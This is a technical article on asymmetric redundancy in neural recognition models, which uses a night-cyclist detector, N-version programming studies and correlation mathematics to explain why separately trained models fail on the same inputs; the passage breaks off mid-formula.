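# Redundancy between recognition models trained on different data

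## Recognition errors that come from training, and why identical copies repeat them

Redundancy is the engineering practice of giving several components the same job so that a system keeps working when one of them fails. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason. Designers of automated vehicles now apply the practice to recognition models, which are programs (today nearly always neural networks) that identify what an image or other sensor reading shows. Redundancy helps only when the components fail on different occasions, but many of a recognition model's errors come from its training data, and identical copies repeat them. A proposed remedy, asymmetric redundancy, uses two or more models trained on different data for the same recognition job, in the hope that one gets right what another gets wrong.

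In a hypothetical example, a carmaker builds a detector that finds road users in camera images and labels each one as a car, motorcycle, pedestrian or cyclist. The company's drivers collected most of the training images on weekday afternoons, so the images contain almost no cyclists at night. One night, a car using the detector comes up behind a cyclist on an unlit road, and the detector reports that the road is empty.

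### How a detector learns from labelled images

Nobody writes down rules for what a cyclist looks like. As the computer scientist Kate Saenko explains in Red Hat Research's *When good models go bad*, developers of modern AI systems cannot do without a set of examples to learn from, and for a pedestrian detector those are images paired with the correct output. The network itself is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. During training a computer runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the label that a person gave the image, and shifts the weights slightly so as to shrink the difference. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times. With images $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and weights $w$, the aim is to make the average penalty small:

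$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $i$, and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the label. If 20 of 100,000 images show a cyclist at night, they account for 0.02% of the terms in the sum, and a detector that misses all 20 can still score very well. If no image shows one, the sum has no term for night cyclists. The trained detector may still recognize them by using what it learned from cyclists by day and pedestrians by night, but training did not require it to.

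No training set can contain every possible image. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image in which each pixel can take $2^{24}$ colours. That allows roughly $2^{6{,}300{,}000}$ different images. Any training set is a tiny sample of these, drawn by a method somebody chose.

### Four ways that training produces a repeatable error

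A training-induced error is a recognition error that is caused by the training data and returns whenever the same conditions do. The night cyclist is the simplest kind, a case missing from the training data. Forsberg and colleagues, who write about aircraft vision systems, call the representativeness of the dataset perhaps the most essential objective of the learning process, and they list weather, geography, time of day and type of sensor among the things it may have to cover. A gap is hard to notice from the output. The network may be confident about an image unlike anything in its training set, and most neural networks have no "don't know" output, as Doran and Reif (2020) point out in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*.

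A large dataset can still mislead a model if some feature often appears with an object in the images but is otherwise unrelated to it. New Electronics' *Momentary lapses of reason* gives the example of a pet classifier that is more likely to answer "cat" when an image contains a cardboard box, because so many people photograph their cats in boxes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a probable case from a safety project. Engineers ran an automated golf cart on rollers in a test room, facing a panel printed with the back of a car. The cart's object detector, a version of the YOLO network, often labelled the entire panel "bed". The printed car stood in a large blank white area, and the engineers thought the most likely explanation was that objects in YOLO's training images had a different context.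 This is plausible but untested, because they left the check, printing the car on a road, for later experiments. The invented detector could go wrong in the same way. If every training image with a single red light in the dark shows a motorcycle, the detector may label a bicycle's rear lamp "motorcycle", and the car will misjudge the bicycle's speed.

Wrong labels affect training through the $y_i$ in the formula. Forsberg and colleagues describe image labelling as cumbersome and error-prone, and a tired annotator is most likely to overlook somebody in a dark image. Each overlooked cyclist becomes an example of empty road, so training penalises the detector for finding the cyclist. Occasional mistakes matter less than consistent ones, because correct labels on similar images outweigh them. When all the annotators overlook the same kind of figure, there are no correct labels to outweigh the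 mistakes.

Finally, somebody may corrupt the training data on purpose, which security researchers call data poisoning. An attacker might add night scenes in which cyclists wear a particular reflective patch, all labelled as empty road. A-SIT's *Sichere Entwicklung von KI-Diensten*, a German-language guide to secure AI development, makes the general point that attackers who gain control of the training data may be able to manipulate the system to their advantage. Forsberg and colleagues consider the risk low in aviation, provided that developers put the data through the same kind of assurance as the rest of the design. A team that downloads its images from the open web does not have this control over its data.

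### What identical copies catch, and what they repeat

Hardware faults differ from errors that come from training. *Robust AI*, a chapter of the textbook MLSysBook, sorts them into transient, permanent and intermittent faults. A typical transient fault is a bit flip, in which a stray particle hits a memory chip and turns a 0 into a 1. Forsberg and colleagues write that neural networks are often exposed to bit flips because the accelerator chips that run them hold large amounts of buffer memory. The traditional remedy is to use three copies of the computer and take a vote on their outputs.

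Running the carmaker's detector on two computers can expose a random hardware fault. If both process the same daylight image of a cyclist and a bit flips in one of them, one computer may report a cyclist while the other reports nothing. A simple comparison then reveals the fault because the bit flip affected only one computer.

The same pair fails at night. The two computers hold the same weights, receive the same image and do the same arithmetic, so both report an empty road and the comparison finds no disagreement. A network that no longer learns in service is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Doran and Reif checked this by presenting one image to a trained network 10,000 times, and the result never changed. They saw no point in running two identical networks side by side, since they expected this to reveal only random hardware errors.

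Engineers call errors like the night-cyclist one systematic, because they follow from the design, not from chance. In a redundant system, each model together with its inputs is one of several parallel channels. When a shared cause makes several channels fail at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Ordinary software has a long record of these. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, recount the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for its format, and the active unit shut down as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. In 2020 all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost together at touchdown in Taipei, and the crew stopped about 30 feet short of the end of the runway.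 The software had by then supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of the problem. Programmers wrote this code by hand, but the same reasoning applies to trained models, because running identical software on identical inputs gives no protection against faults in that software.

Some guidance on AI doesn't clearly separate hardware faults from the model's own errors. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running several identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. It cites the two AI chips in each Tesla computer as a known use. The pattern is meant to address faulty or malicious hardware and also the uncertainty of the AI component itself. The advice is sound for hardware, but it can help with the model's own errors only if the copies receive different inputs, say from two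 cameras. Even that helps little, because two cameras on one car would both film the same cyclist in the dark. Ashmore and colleagues observe that sensors on one vehicle sample the same real-world situation, so their readings will seldom differ much while they are working properly.

### A second model trained on the same data

A developer who sees this might keep the dataset but train the second detector afresh, with another random starting point or a different architecture. This same-data redundancy gives the two models different weights, and one of them may happen to recognise a night cyclist that the other misses. But both models minimise a sum of errors over the same training examples, and situations missing from the dataset add nothing to that sum.

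Doran and Reif measured how many errors two such models share, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared two small, fully connected networks trained on the same 60,000 images. The networks differed only in the precision of their internal signals, which was one bit in the first and two bits in the second. On 10,000 test images, they made 160 and 151 errors respectively. The published error rates imply that both networks were wrong on 126 images, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three. The networks gave the same wrong digit on 112 of those 126 images.

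Those last two numbers show the difference between a joint failure and an agreed error. A joint failure is an input that all the models get wrong, and it is also an agreed error if they all give the same wrong output. Agreed errors are more dangerous because comparing the models' outputs doesn't reveal them. In the digit test, a comparison would have flagged 73 images and passed 112 wrong answers as correct.

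Changing the architecture helped more. When Doran and Reif paired the one-bit network, which is fully connected, with a convolutional network (a design that scans an image in small patches) trained on the same 60,000 digits, the agreed errors fell to 19. Much of that improvement came from the convolutional network being more accurate, with 42 errors in all. The one-bit network still gave the same wrong digit for close to half of those 42.

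The experiment shows that models trained on the same data fail together far more often than they would by chance, but it does not show how much of this overlap new data would remove. Some handwritten digits are so badly formed that any reader might get them wrong, and the error counts do not separate those errors from errors due to the training set.

### From N-version programming to N-version machine learning

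Identical copies of conventional software also repeat each other's faults, so engineers developed ways to build redundant versions differently. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977, as a software counterpart to replicated hardware. Several teams write programs from the same specification without contacting each other, and a voter compares the programs' outputs as they run in parallel. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent work would make identical faults much rarer. Airliners use related ideas. The Airbus A320, for example, has five dissimilar computers running four dissimilar software packages, according to Military Embedded Systems.

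Researchers long disputed how far independently written programs fail independently, but it was never in doubt that the method cannot correct a wrong requirement. If the specification omits a case, every team may omit it too. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Peter Bishop identified such omissions and ambiguities as an important source of shared faults. Ashmore and colleagues find the same caution in RTCA/DO-178C, the main assurance standard for airborne software, which treats whatever the teams completed before their versions diverged as a possible source of common errors.

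This is the strongest reason in principle for changing the data and not only the network. A learned detector has no written definition of a cyclist, so the labelled images serve as its specification. Training two networks with different architectures on the same dataset is therefore like giving two programming teams the same faulty requirements. This analogy does not show how many errors a second dataset would catch.

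Bloomfield and colleagues mention studies of character recognition from the late 1990s, which found that carefully planning how each channel is trained could make the channels more diverse, though practical advice on how to do this was very limited. The approach is now called N-version machine learning, which means running several different models, or one model on several versions of the input, and combining the outputs. The name goes back to Fumio Machida's *N-Version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), which *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) cites as earlier work.

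The term "N-version" doesn't specify what differs between the versions. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) lists different architectures, different subsets of the data and different random starting points as ways to introduce diversity, and seems to treat them as interchangeable. It also describes ensembles of networks as combining models "that make independent errors", an assumption the digit experiment doesn't justify. A claim that an N-version system improves reliability is therefore little evidence of how well it recognizes cyclists at night unless we know whether the versions had different training data.

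### The terms

The term "asymmetric redundancy" has no established source in the sense defined above, where the channels do the same job and differ only in their training data. Engineers more often speak of "diverse" or "dissimilar" redundancy, which covers any difference between the channels, including different sensors or manufacturers. "Asymmetric" also has competing uses. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) applies it to systems in which a primary program does the work and a secondary one checks it, and classes N-version programming as symmetric because its versions perform equivalent functions. Bloomfield and colleagues use "asymmetric diversity" to describe a small model car in which one network classifies the track ahead as straight or curved and a specialist network for that case then steers.

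"Different data" can mean different images from the same source or images from a different source. A data source is the whole process that produces a dataset, including where and how people collected the images, which ones they kept, and who labelled them under what instructions. Suppose the carmaker trains a second detector on 100,000 new images from the same drivers on the same weekday afternoons. The pair counts as asymmetric because no image appears in both sets, but the source is the same and the night cyclists are still missing. Street cameras that record around the clock in a city full of bicycles would be a different source, and a detector trained on their images would at least have a chance to learn to recognise cyclists at night.

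## Why separately trained models still fail on the same inputs

Separately trained models, like separately written programs, usually fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the detector trained on the street cameras' images and the carmaker's own detector are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of 1%, or one input in 10,000. Early analyses of N-version programming multiplied the failure rates of separately written programs in the same way.

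### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions (one is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The two universities used different computers and compilers, but all the students worked in Pascal from the same written specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

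Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, since a common test might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They ran the resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

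Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson measured the discrepancy with a z-statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. They got 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

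In one pair of programs, the Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and the Irvine program failed on all of those too. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one input. The two programs did not necessarily give the same wrong answer on the inputs where both failed.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They judged that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment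 had already debugged. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses, though the most experienced real-time programmer also produced several of the shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. But the main finding has held up. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code calculates that if the programs had failed independently, there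 would have been 6 multiple failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The observed numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

Redundancy can still bring a large benefit when programs do not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that Knight and Leveson also looked at every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. On average these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

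The software experiments provide less evidence about what happens when the specification itself changes, which is the question that matters most for training data. Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment with three specifications, each in a different specification language, but the same person wrote all three, so they differed only in form. The equivalent for a detector would be to have the same annotators relabel the same images with different software.

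### Why some inputs defeat many versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. They consider the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty function, $t(x)$, is the proportion of that population that would fail on input $x$. (Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors and write it as $\theta(x)$.) An easy input might have a difficulty of 0.0001 and a hard one 0.6.

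Now draw two programs at random from the population, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. On a given input $x$, each fails with probability $t(x)$, so both fail with probability $t(x)^2$. Up to this point the failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so we have to average over all the inputs $X$ that the system may meet, weighted by how often each occurs. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

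$$P(\text{both fail})=E[t(X)^2]=\big(E[t(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(t(X)\big)$$

The squared mean is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. A variance is never negative, so on average two programs from one population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail together exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

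They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The correct figure is the average of $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, which is 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, which raises the probability of tails for the other coin.

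The theorem describes averages over the population, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs fail together less often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee note that such a pair doesn't refute the theorem, just as two heads in a row don't prove that a coin is biased.

### One dataset, or two samples from one source

The argument also applies to recognition models if we replace writing a program with training a network. A trained network is deterministic, so the randomness in $t(x)$ comes from how it was trained. The same data source could have yielded many different datasets, depending on which streets the drivers took and which afternoons they worked. Training also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. The difficulty $t(x)$ is the probability that a network gets $x$ wrong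 when its dataset and seed are both drawn at random.

Two networks trained on the same dataset share one of these draws. Write $t_D(x)$ for the probability that a network trained on a particular dataset $D$ gets $x$ wrong, with only the seed left to chance. If we average $t_D(x)$ over all the datasets the source might have yielded, we get $t(x)$ back. Two networks with the same dataset and different seeds are both wrong on $x$ with probability $t_D(x)^2$. Averaging this over datasets adds a variance, by the same rule as before:

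$$E_D\big[t_D(x)^2\big]=t(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(t_D(x)\big)$$

Averaging over inputs as well then gives the joint failure rate for same-data redundancy:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\big(E[t(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(t(X)\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}_D(t_D(X))\big]$$

The final term is the average variance due to the dataset. It is large when chance differences in what was collected determine whether networks learn to handle an input. Suppose one year's dataset includes a few dozen cyclists at dusk and another year's includes none. Any two networks trained on the first dataset may both recognize cyclists at dusk, while any two trained on the second may both fail.

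If the carmaker trains each network on its own sample from the source, with no images in common, the datasets are two separate draws. On input $x$ both networks are then wrong with probability $t(x)^2$, and

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\big(E[t(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(t(X)\big)$$

Training the networks on separate datasets removes only the variance due to the dataset, so cyclists at night are as hard to recognize as before. The comparison assumes that each network gets as many images as before. If a developer instead splits one dataset in half, each network has less to learn from, which will probably raise $t(x)$.

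Doran and Reif's digit test could not measure the variance due to the dataset. To measure it, an experimenter needs some pairs of networks in which both are trained on the same dataset, and other pairs in which each is trained on a separate sample from the same source. The variance due to the dataset is the difference between the joint failure rates of the two kinds of pairs.

Experiments of this kind are much easier with networks than with conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the difficulty function for a real software project, because it would take many separately written programs. A laboratory can train 20 networks on 20 samples and count how many get each test image wrong, though this is still expensive if every sample needs new labels.

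### Two different sources

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when all the versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own population of possible programs and therefore its own difficulty function. For recognition models the methods become data sources. Source A might be the carmaker's drivers and source B the street cameras, with difficulty functions $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$. One network from each source is wrong on a given input with probability $t_A(x)\,t_B(x)$, and over all inputs

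$$P(\text{both wrong})=E[t_A(X)]\,E[t_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(t_A(X),t_B(X)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A's networks tend to be hard for B's as well, zero if there is no tendency either way, and negative if inputs that are hard for A's networks tend to be easy for B's. When it is negative, a network from A and one from B can fail together less often than independence predicts. This possibility is the main theoretical argument for asymmetric redundancy, because a variance cannot be negative.

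Even when the covariance is positive, a pair with one network from each source fails jointly no more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. This is because $(t_A(x)-t_B(x))^2$ can't be negative, so the average of $t_A t_B$ is at most halfway between the averages of $t_A^2$ and $t_B^2$. But the mixed pair may well do worse than a pair from A alone if B is a poor source. For example, a carmaker with excellent images of its own gains little from adding a network trained on a small, badly labelled dataset, however different that dataset is.

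Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the same mathematics to hardware and thought the covariance would probably not be negative in practice. But one of his examples, in which it could be, is similar to the case of data sources. Two manufacturers build components to the same design but test them differently, so each weeds out the components that fail under a different kind of stress and sells the rest. Data sources can complement each other in this way when a developer knows which conditions the first one covers poorly and chooses a second that covers them well. Darkness, distance and obstruction push the covariance upwards, because they make a cyclist harder to recognise whoever collected the images.

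### What the formulas give for night cyclists

Some invented numbers show how much these terms matter. Suppose night cyclists and similar scenes make up 2% of the inputs the car meets. Networks trained on data from A get these wrong half the time, and they get everything else wrong 0.1% of the time. The average error rate of a single network is

$$0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.001\approx0.011$$

or about 1.1%. If two such networks failed independently, they would both be wrong on about 0.012% of inputs.

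With two networks trained on separate samples from A, both are wrong on a quarter of the night scenes and on one in a million of the other inputs:

$$0.02\times0.5^2+0.98\times0.001^2\approx0.005$$

Both networks are wrong on the same scene 0.5% of the time, about 41 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When one network makes an error, there is a 91% chance that the scene lies in the gap, where the other network has a 50% chance of being wrong too. A developer who saw a 1.1% error rate and assumed independence would expect the second network to catch 99% of the first one's errors, but it would catch only 54%.

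If the two networks share a dataset, their joint failure rate depends on why they fail half the time at night. If these failures depend only on the random seed, whichever dataset is drawn from A, then the variance due to the dataset is zero and the pair fails together on 0.5% of inputs, as before. At the other extreme, the failures depend only on the dataset. Half of the possible datasets then produce networks that always recognise night cyclists, and the rest produce networks that never do. If the remaining errors also depend only on the dataset, two networks with the same dataset are always right or wrong together, and their joint failure rate is the full 1.1%. In this example, training the second network on a fresh sample from the same source can therefore reduce joint failures by a factor of about two at most.

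Now take the second network from source B, and let B have a gap of its own that also covers 2% of inputs and has the same error rates. The street cameras record all night, but they might never have filmed a motorway. If the gaps don't overlap at all, one network is nearly always right where the other is weak:

$$0.02\times0.5\times0.001+0.02\times0.001\times0.5+0.96\times0.001^2\approx0.00002$$

The two networks are both wrong on about 0.002% of inputs, which is roughly a sixth of the rate expected if their errors were independent and less than a two-hundredth of the rate for two networks from A.

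This gain shrinks quickly if the gaps overlap, though. If half of each gap is shared, so that 1% of inputs are hard for both networks, both are wrong on a quarter of that 1%. The joint failure rate rises to about 0.25%, half the rate for two networks from A. Sharing only 2% of each gap, or 0.04% of all inputs, brings the joint failure rate back to 0.012%, the rate expected if failures were independent. Chance alone would produce that much overlap, because each gap covers 2% of inputs and two gaps placed at random would share 2% of that 2%.

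The example also leaves out inputs that are hard for every network. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a cyclist so far away that networks from either source miss it half the time. Those images add 0.025 percentage points to the joint failure rate, about 12 times the 0.002% the pair had without them. The joint failure rate of a pair with complementary gaps may therefore depend almost entirely on errors that no change of dataset removes.

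All of these rates depend on the inputs the car encounters. A delivery van that works at night might encounter the gap in 10% of its inputs instead of 2%, and two networks from A would then fail together on 2.5% of them. Testing can miss the problem entirely. If the carmaker's afternoon drivers also collect the test images, and these contain no night cyclists, the measured joint failure rate will be around 0.0001%, which is 5,000 times lower than the rate in ordinary driving.

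### More networks from the same source

Whether training more networks on one source can make up for the lack of a second depends on how the system combines them. If one correct network is enough, for example because any detector can trigger the brakes, then each extra network trained on A halves the joint failures in A's gap. It would take ten networks trained on A to match one trained on A and one trained on B, if the two sources have separate gaps, and each extra network could cause more false alarms.

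Majority voting does worse because each network is wrong half the time in the invented gap, so the majority is also wrong half the time, whether there are three networks or 21. Voting removes almost all the scattered errors elsewhere, but this only lowers the failure rate from 1.1% for a single network to 1%. Eckhardt and Lee prove more generally that, as the number of versions grows, majority voting removes the failures on inputs with difficulty below one half and makes failure almost certain on inputs with difficulty above it.

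They describe a population in which 60% of programs fail on some subset of inputs, a case they consider perhaps highly unlikely. Such a case is easier to imagine for trained networks. If the source of their training data contains no night cyclists, most networks might well miss them and outvote the minority that happened to detect them.

Even when each input causes only a small share of the versions to fail, dependence between failures increases the number of versions that voting requires. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails twice in 10,000 uses, no input causes more than 10% of the versions to fail, and the designers need a failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume.

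### Why a small correlation matters when errors are rare

Nobody can read a difficulty function off two finished networks. What an engineer can measure is how often each is wrong and how often both are. The usual summary is the error correlation $\rho$, the Pearson correlation between two variables that are 1 when the respective network is wrong and 0 when it is right. If both networks have the error rate $p$, each variable has variance $p(1-p)$, and their covariance is the joint failure rate minus $p^2$. Therefore

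$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

and, rearranged,

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\rho\,p(1-p)+p^2$$

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the joint failure rate is about $\rho p+p^2$. The first term is larger whenever $\rho$ exceeds $p$, and $p$ is tiny for a good network. With a correlation of 0.1, which many fields would consider weak, two networks that are each wrong on 1% of inputs are both wrong on about 0.11%, 11 times the rate for independence. If each is wrong on 0.01% of inputs, the joint failure rate is about 1,000 times the rate for independence. Nearly all the joint failures in the second case come from the correlation. If the correlation stayed the same, making each network ten times more accurate would reduce joint failures by a factor of about ten, compared with a hundred if the failures were independent.

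The same formula gives the error correlations for the night cyclist example:

| Pair of networks | Both wrong (% of inputs) | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset from A | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.45 to 1 |
| Separate samples from A | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A and B, half of each gap shared | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Independent errors | 0.012 | 0 |
| A and B, gaps separate | 0.002 | −0.009 |

The correlations in the bottom two rows are almost identical, yet the joint failure rates differ by a factor of nearly six, because rare errors cannot be strongly negatively correlated. The joint failure rate can't fall below zero, so $\rho$ can't fall below $-p/(1-p)$, which is about −0.011 here. For accurate networks, the whole range from independence to never failing together therefore corresponds to values of $\rho$ between zero and slightly below zero. Engineers would need a very large number of test images to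 find out where in this range a pair lies.

Image classifiers trained on different data still make correlated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found correlations close to 0.60 even for its most diverse classifiers, which differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. At that level, a second network with a small error rate removes only about 40% of the first one's errors.

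Hardware engineers have long used a similar quantity, the beta factor, which is the probability that a failure in one channel is accompanied by failure of the others from a common cause. For small $p$ it is close to $\rho$. Littlewood cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4 for cases where some data exist. He also questions treating the factor as constant while engineers improve the components. If the improvements mainly remove errors that the channels don't share, shared errors make up a growing proportion of those that remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

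The same could happen to a pair of detectors. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.05%, so the correlation between their errors is only 0.04. Their developers then reduce each detector's error rate to 0.1%, but the only errors they fix are on inputs that the other detector already got right. The correlation rises to 0.5, even though the pair still fails together on 0.05% of inputs.

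## Splitting one dataset between models

The cheapest way to give two models different training data is to divide an existing dataset. The carmaker could randomly split its 100,000 labelled images into two sets of 50,000 and train one detector on each. The detectors would have no training images in common, and nobody would have to collect or label new ones.

Splitting a dataset between two detectors keeps them from sharing isolated labeling errors. If an annotator overlooks a cyclist in one image through inattention, the error affects only the detector trained on that image. But gaps, misleading features and mistakes that all the annotators make run through the whole dataset, so they affect both detectors. In the formulas for joint failure, a split can at best remove the variance due to the dataset.

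In practice it may not remove all of that. A random half is as good as a separate draw from the source only if the images are independent, and frames from a car's camera are not. If the carmaker randomly assigns single frames to each half, both detectors train on the same streets in the same weather, and often on the same cyclist a fraction of a second apart. Assigning whole drives would avoid these near-duplicates. But if the year's driving included no cyclists at dusk, neither half has any, whereas a second year's driving might.

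Each detector also trains on half as many images, so finding out whether the pair has fewer joint failures requires an experiment.

### Letters and photographs

The correlation of nearly 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues found for their most diverse classifiers comes from an experiment of this kind. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on two standard collections of small images. EMNIST has handwritten letters in 26 classes, with 60,000 images for training, and CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. They varied three things within each pair. The two networks shared their training images or had disjoint halves of them. Both networks had two convolutional layers, or one had a third layer. Their random starting weights came from the same initialiser (the rule for drawing those weights) or from different ones. The researchers ran each of the eight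 combinations ten times.

Splitting the data lowered the error correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the initialiser changed it by at most 0.01. Doran and Reif had found a much larger effect of architecture on their digits, but they paired a fully connected network with a convolutional one, whereas the architectures here differed by a single layer. Even when the networks differed in data, architecture and initialiser, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that their errors were independent.

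The networks trained on disjoint halves were also less accurate. The table shows the pairs with the same architecture and initialiser. Its last column gives the joint failure rate, calculated here from the published averages for error rate and correlation.

| Pair of networks | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Both wrong (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same data | 91.17 | 0.71 | 6.5 |
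| EMNIST, disjoint halves | 89.65 | 0.58 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, same data | 72.27 | 0.73 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10, disjoint halves | 66.10 | 0.66 | 26.3 |

The joint failure rate stayed at 6.5% on EMNIST and rose by four percentage points on CIFAR-10. The correlation fell anyway because it depends on how common shared errors are relative to the errors that only one network made. On EMNIST, the errors that each network made alone rose from about 2.3% of the images to 3.9%. A developer who looked only at the correlation would think that the split had made the pair safer.

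Gottschalk and colleagues report a joint accuracy of about 93.5% for an ordinary pair on EMNIST, which matches the calculated joint failure rate of 6.5%. However, they define joint accuracy in one place as the share of images that at least one network gets right, and in another as the accuracy of a single answer obtained by adding the two networks' probabilities. The first definition fits better, since adding the probabilities of five such networks gave an accuracy of only 93%. They report no joint accuracy for the split pairs, so those joint failure rates rest on the formula alone.

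A more serious problem with the comparison is that the same-data networks were more accurate than the others, by 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and six points on CIFAR-10, many times the variation between runs. According to the paper, every network trained on only half of the training data, so that the same-data pairs would have no advantage. If so, all the networks should be about equally accurate, because a network's accuracy cannot depend on whether another network trained on the same images. The most likely explanation is that the same-data networks trained on the full set.

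If so, the experiment compares the two options a developer has with a fixed dataset, and splitting it brought no benefit. The experiment does not isolate the effect of keeping the images separate. If two networks trained on the same half had the split networks' error rate and the same-data pair's correlation, the same formula implies that both would be wrong on 7.7% of EMNIST images and 27.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Training them on separate halves would then remove about a sixth of these joint failures on EMNIST and about an eighteenth on CIFAR-10. These estimates are rough because nobody measured the correlation between two networks trained on the same half.

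### Errors made with confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether the correlation merely reflects the mix of easy and hard images. They sorted the test images by the sum of the two networks' softmax entropies and divided them into eight equal groups. Softmax entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it is low when the network is confident.

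In the most uncertain eighth of the EMNIST images, the correlation was about 0.45 for same-data pairs and between 0.25 and 0.28 for split pairs. In the next most uncertain eighth, splitting the data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.4. In the four most confident eighths, the correlation was at least 0.96 with or without a split, and when one network made an error, the other nearly always made it too.

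These groups contain few errors, so a handful of images may determine the figures. Some of those images may be impossible for any network to classify correctly, since a capital I and a small l, for example, can be the same pen stroke. But a developer cannot rely on the confidence of a split pair to expose such errors, because both networks are confident and most likely give the same answer.

### Training two networks to fail differently

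Since changes of data, architecture and starting weights had left so much correlation, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train it away. They trained two networks together on the same EMNIST letters and added a penalty to the usual one:

$$J=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{h_1(x_m)\neq y_m\}\log\big(1-p_2(h_1(x_m))\big)+\mathbb{1}\{h_2(x_m)\neq y_m\}\log\big(1-p_1(h_2(x_m))\big)\Big]$$

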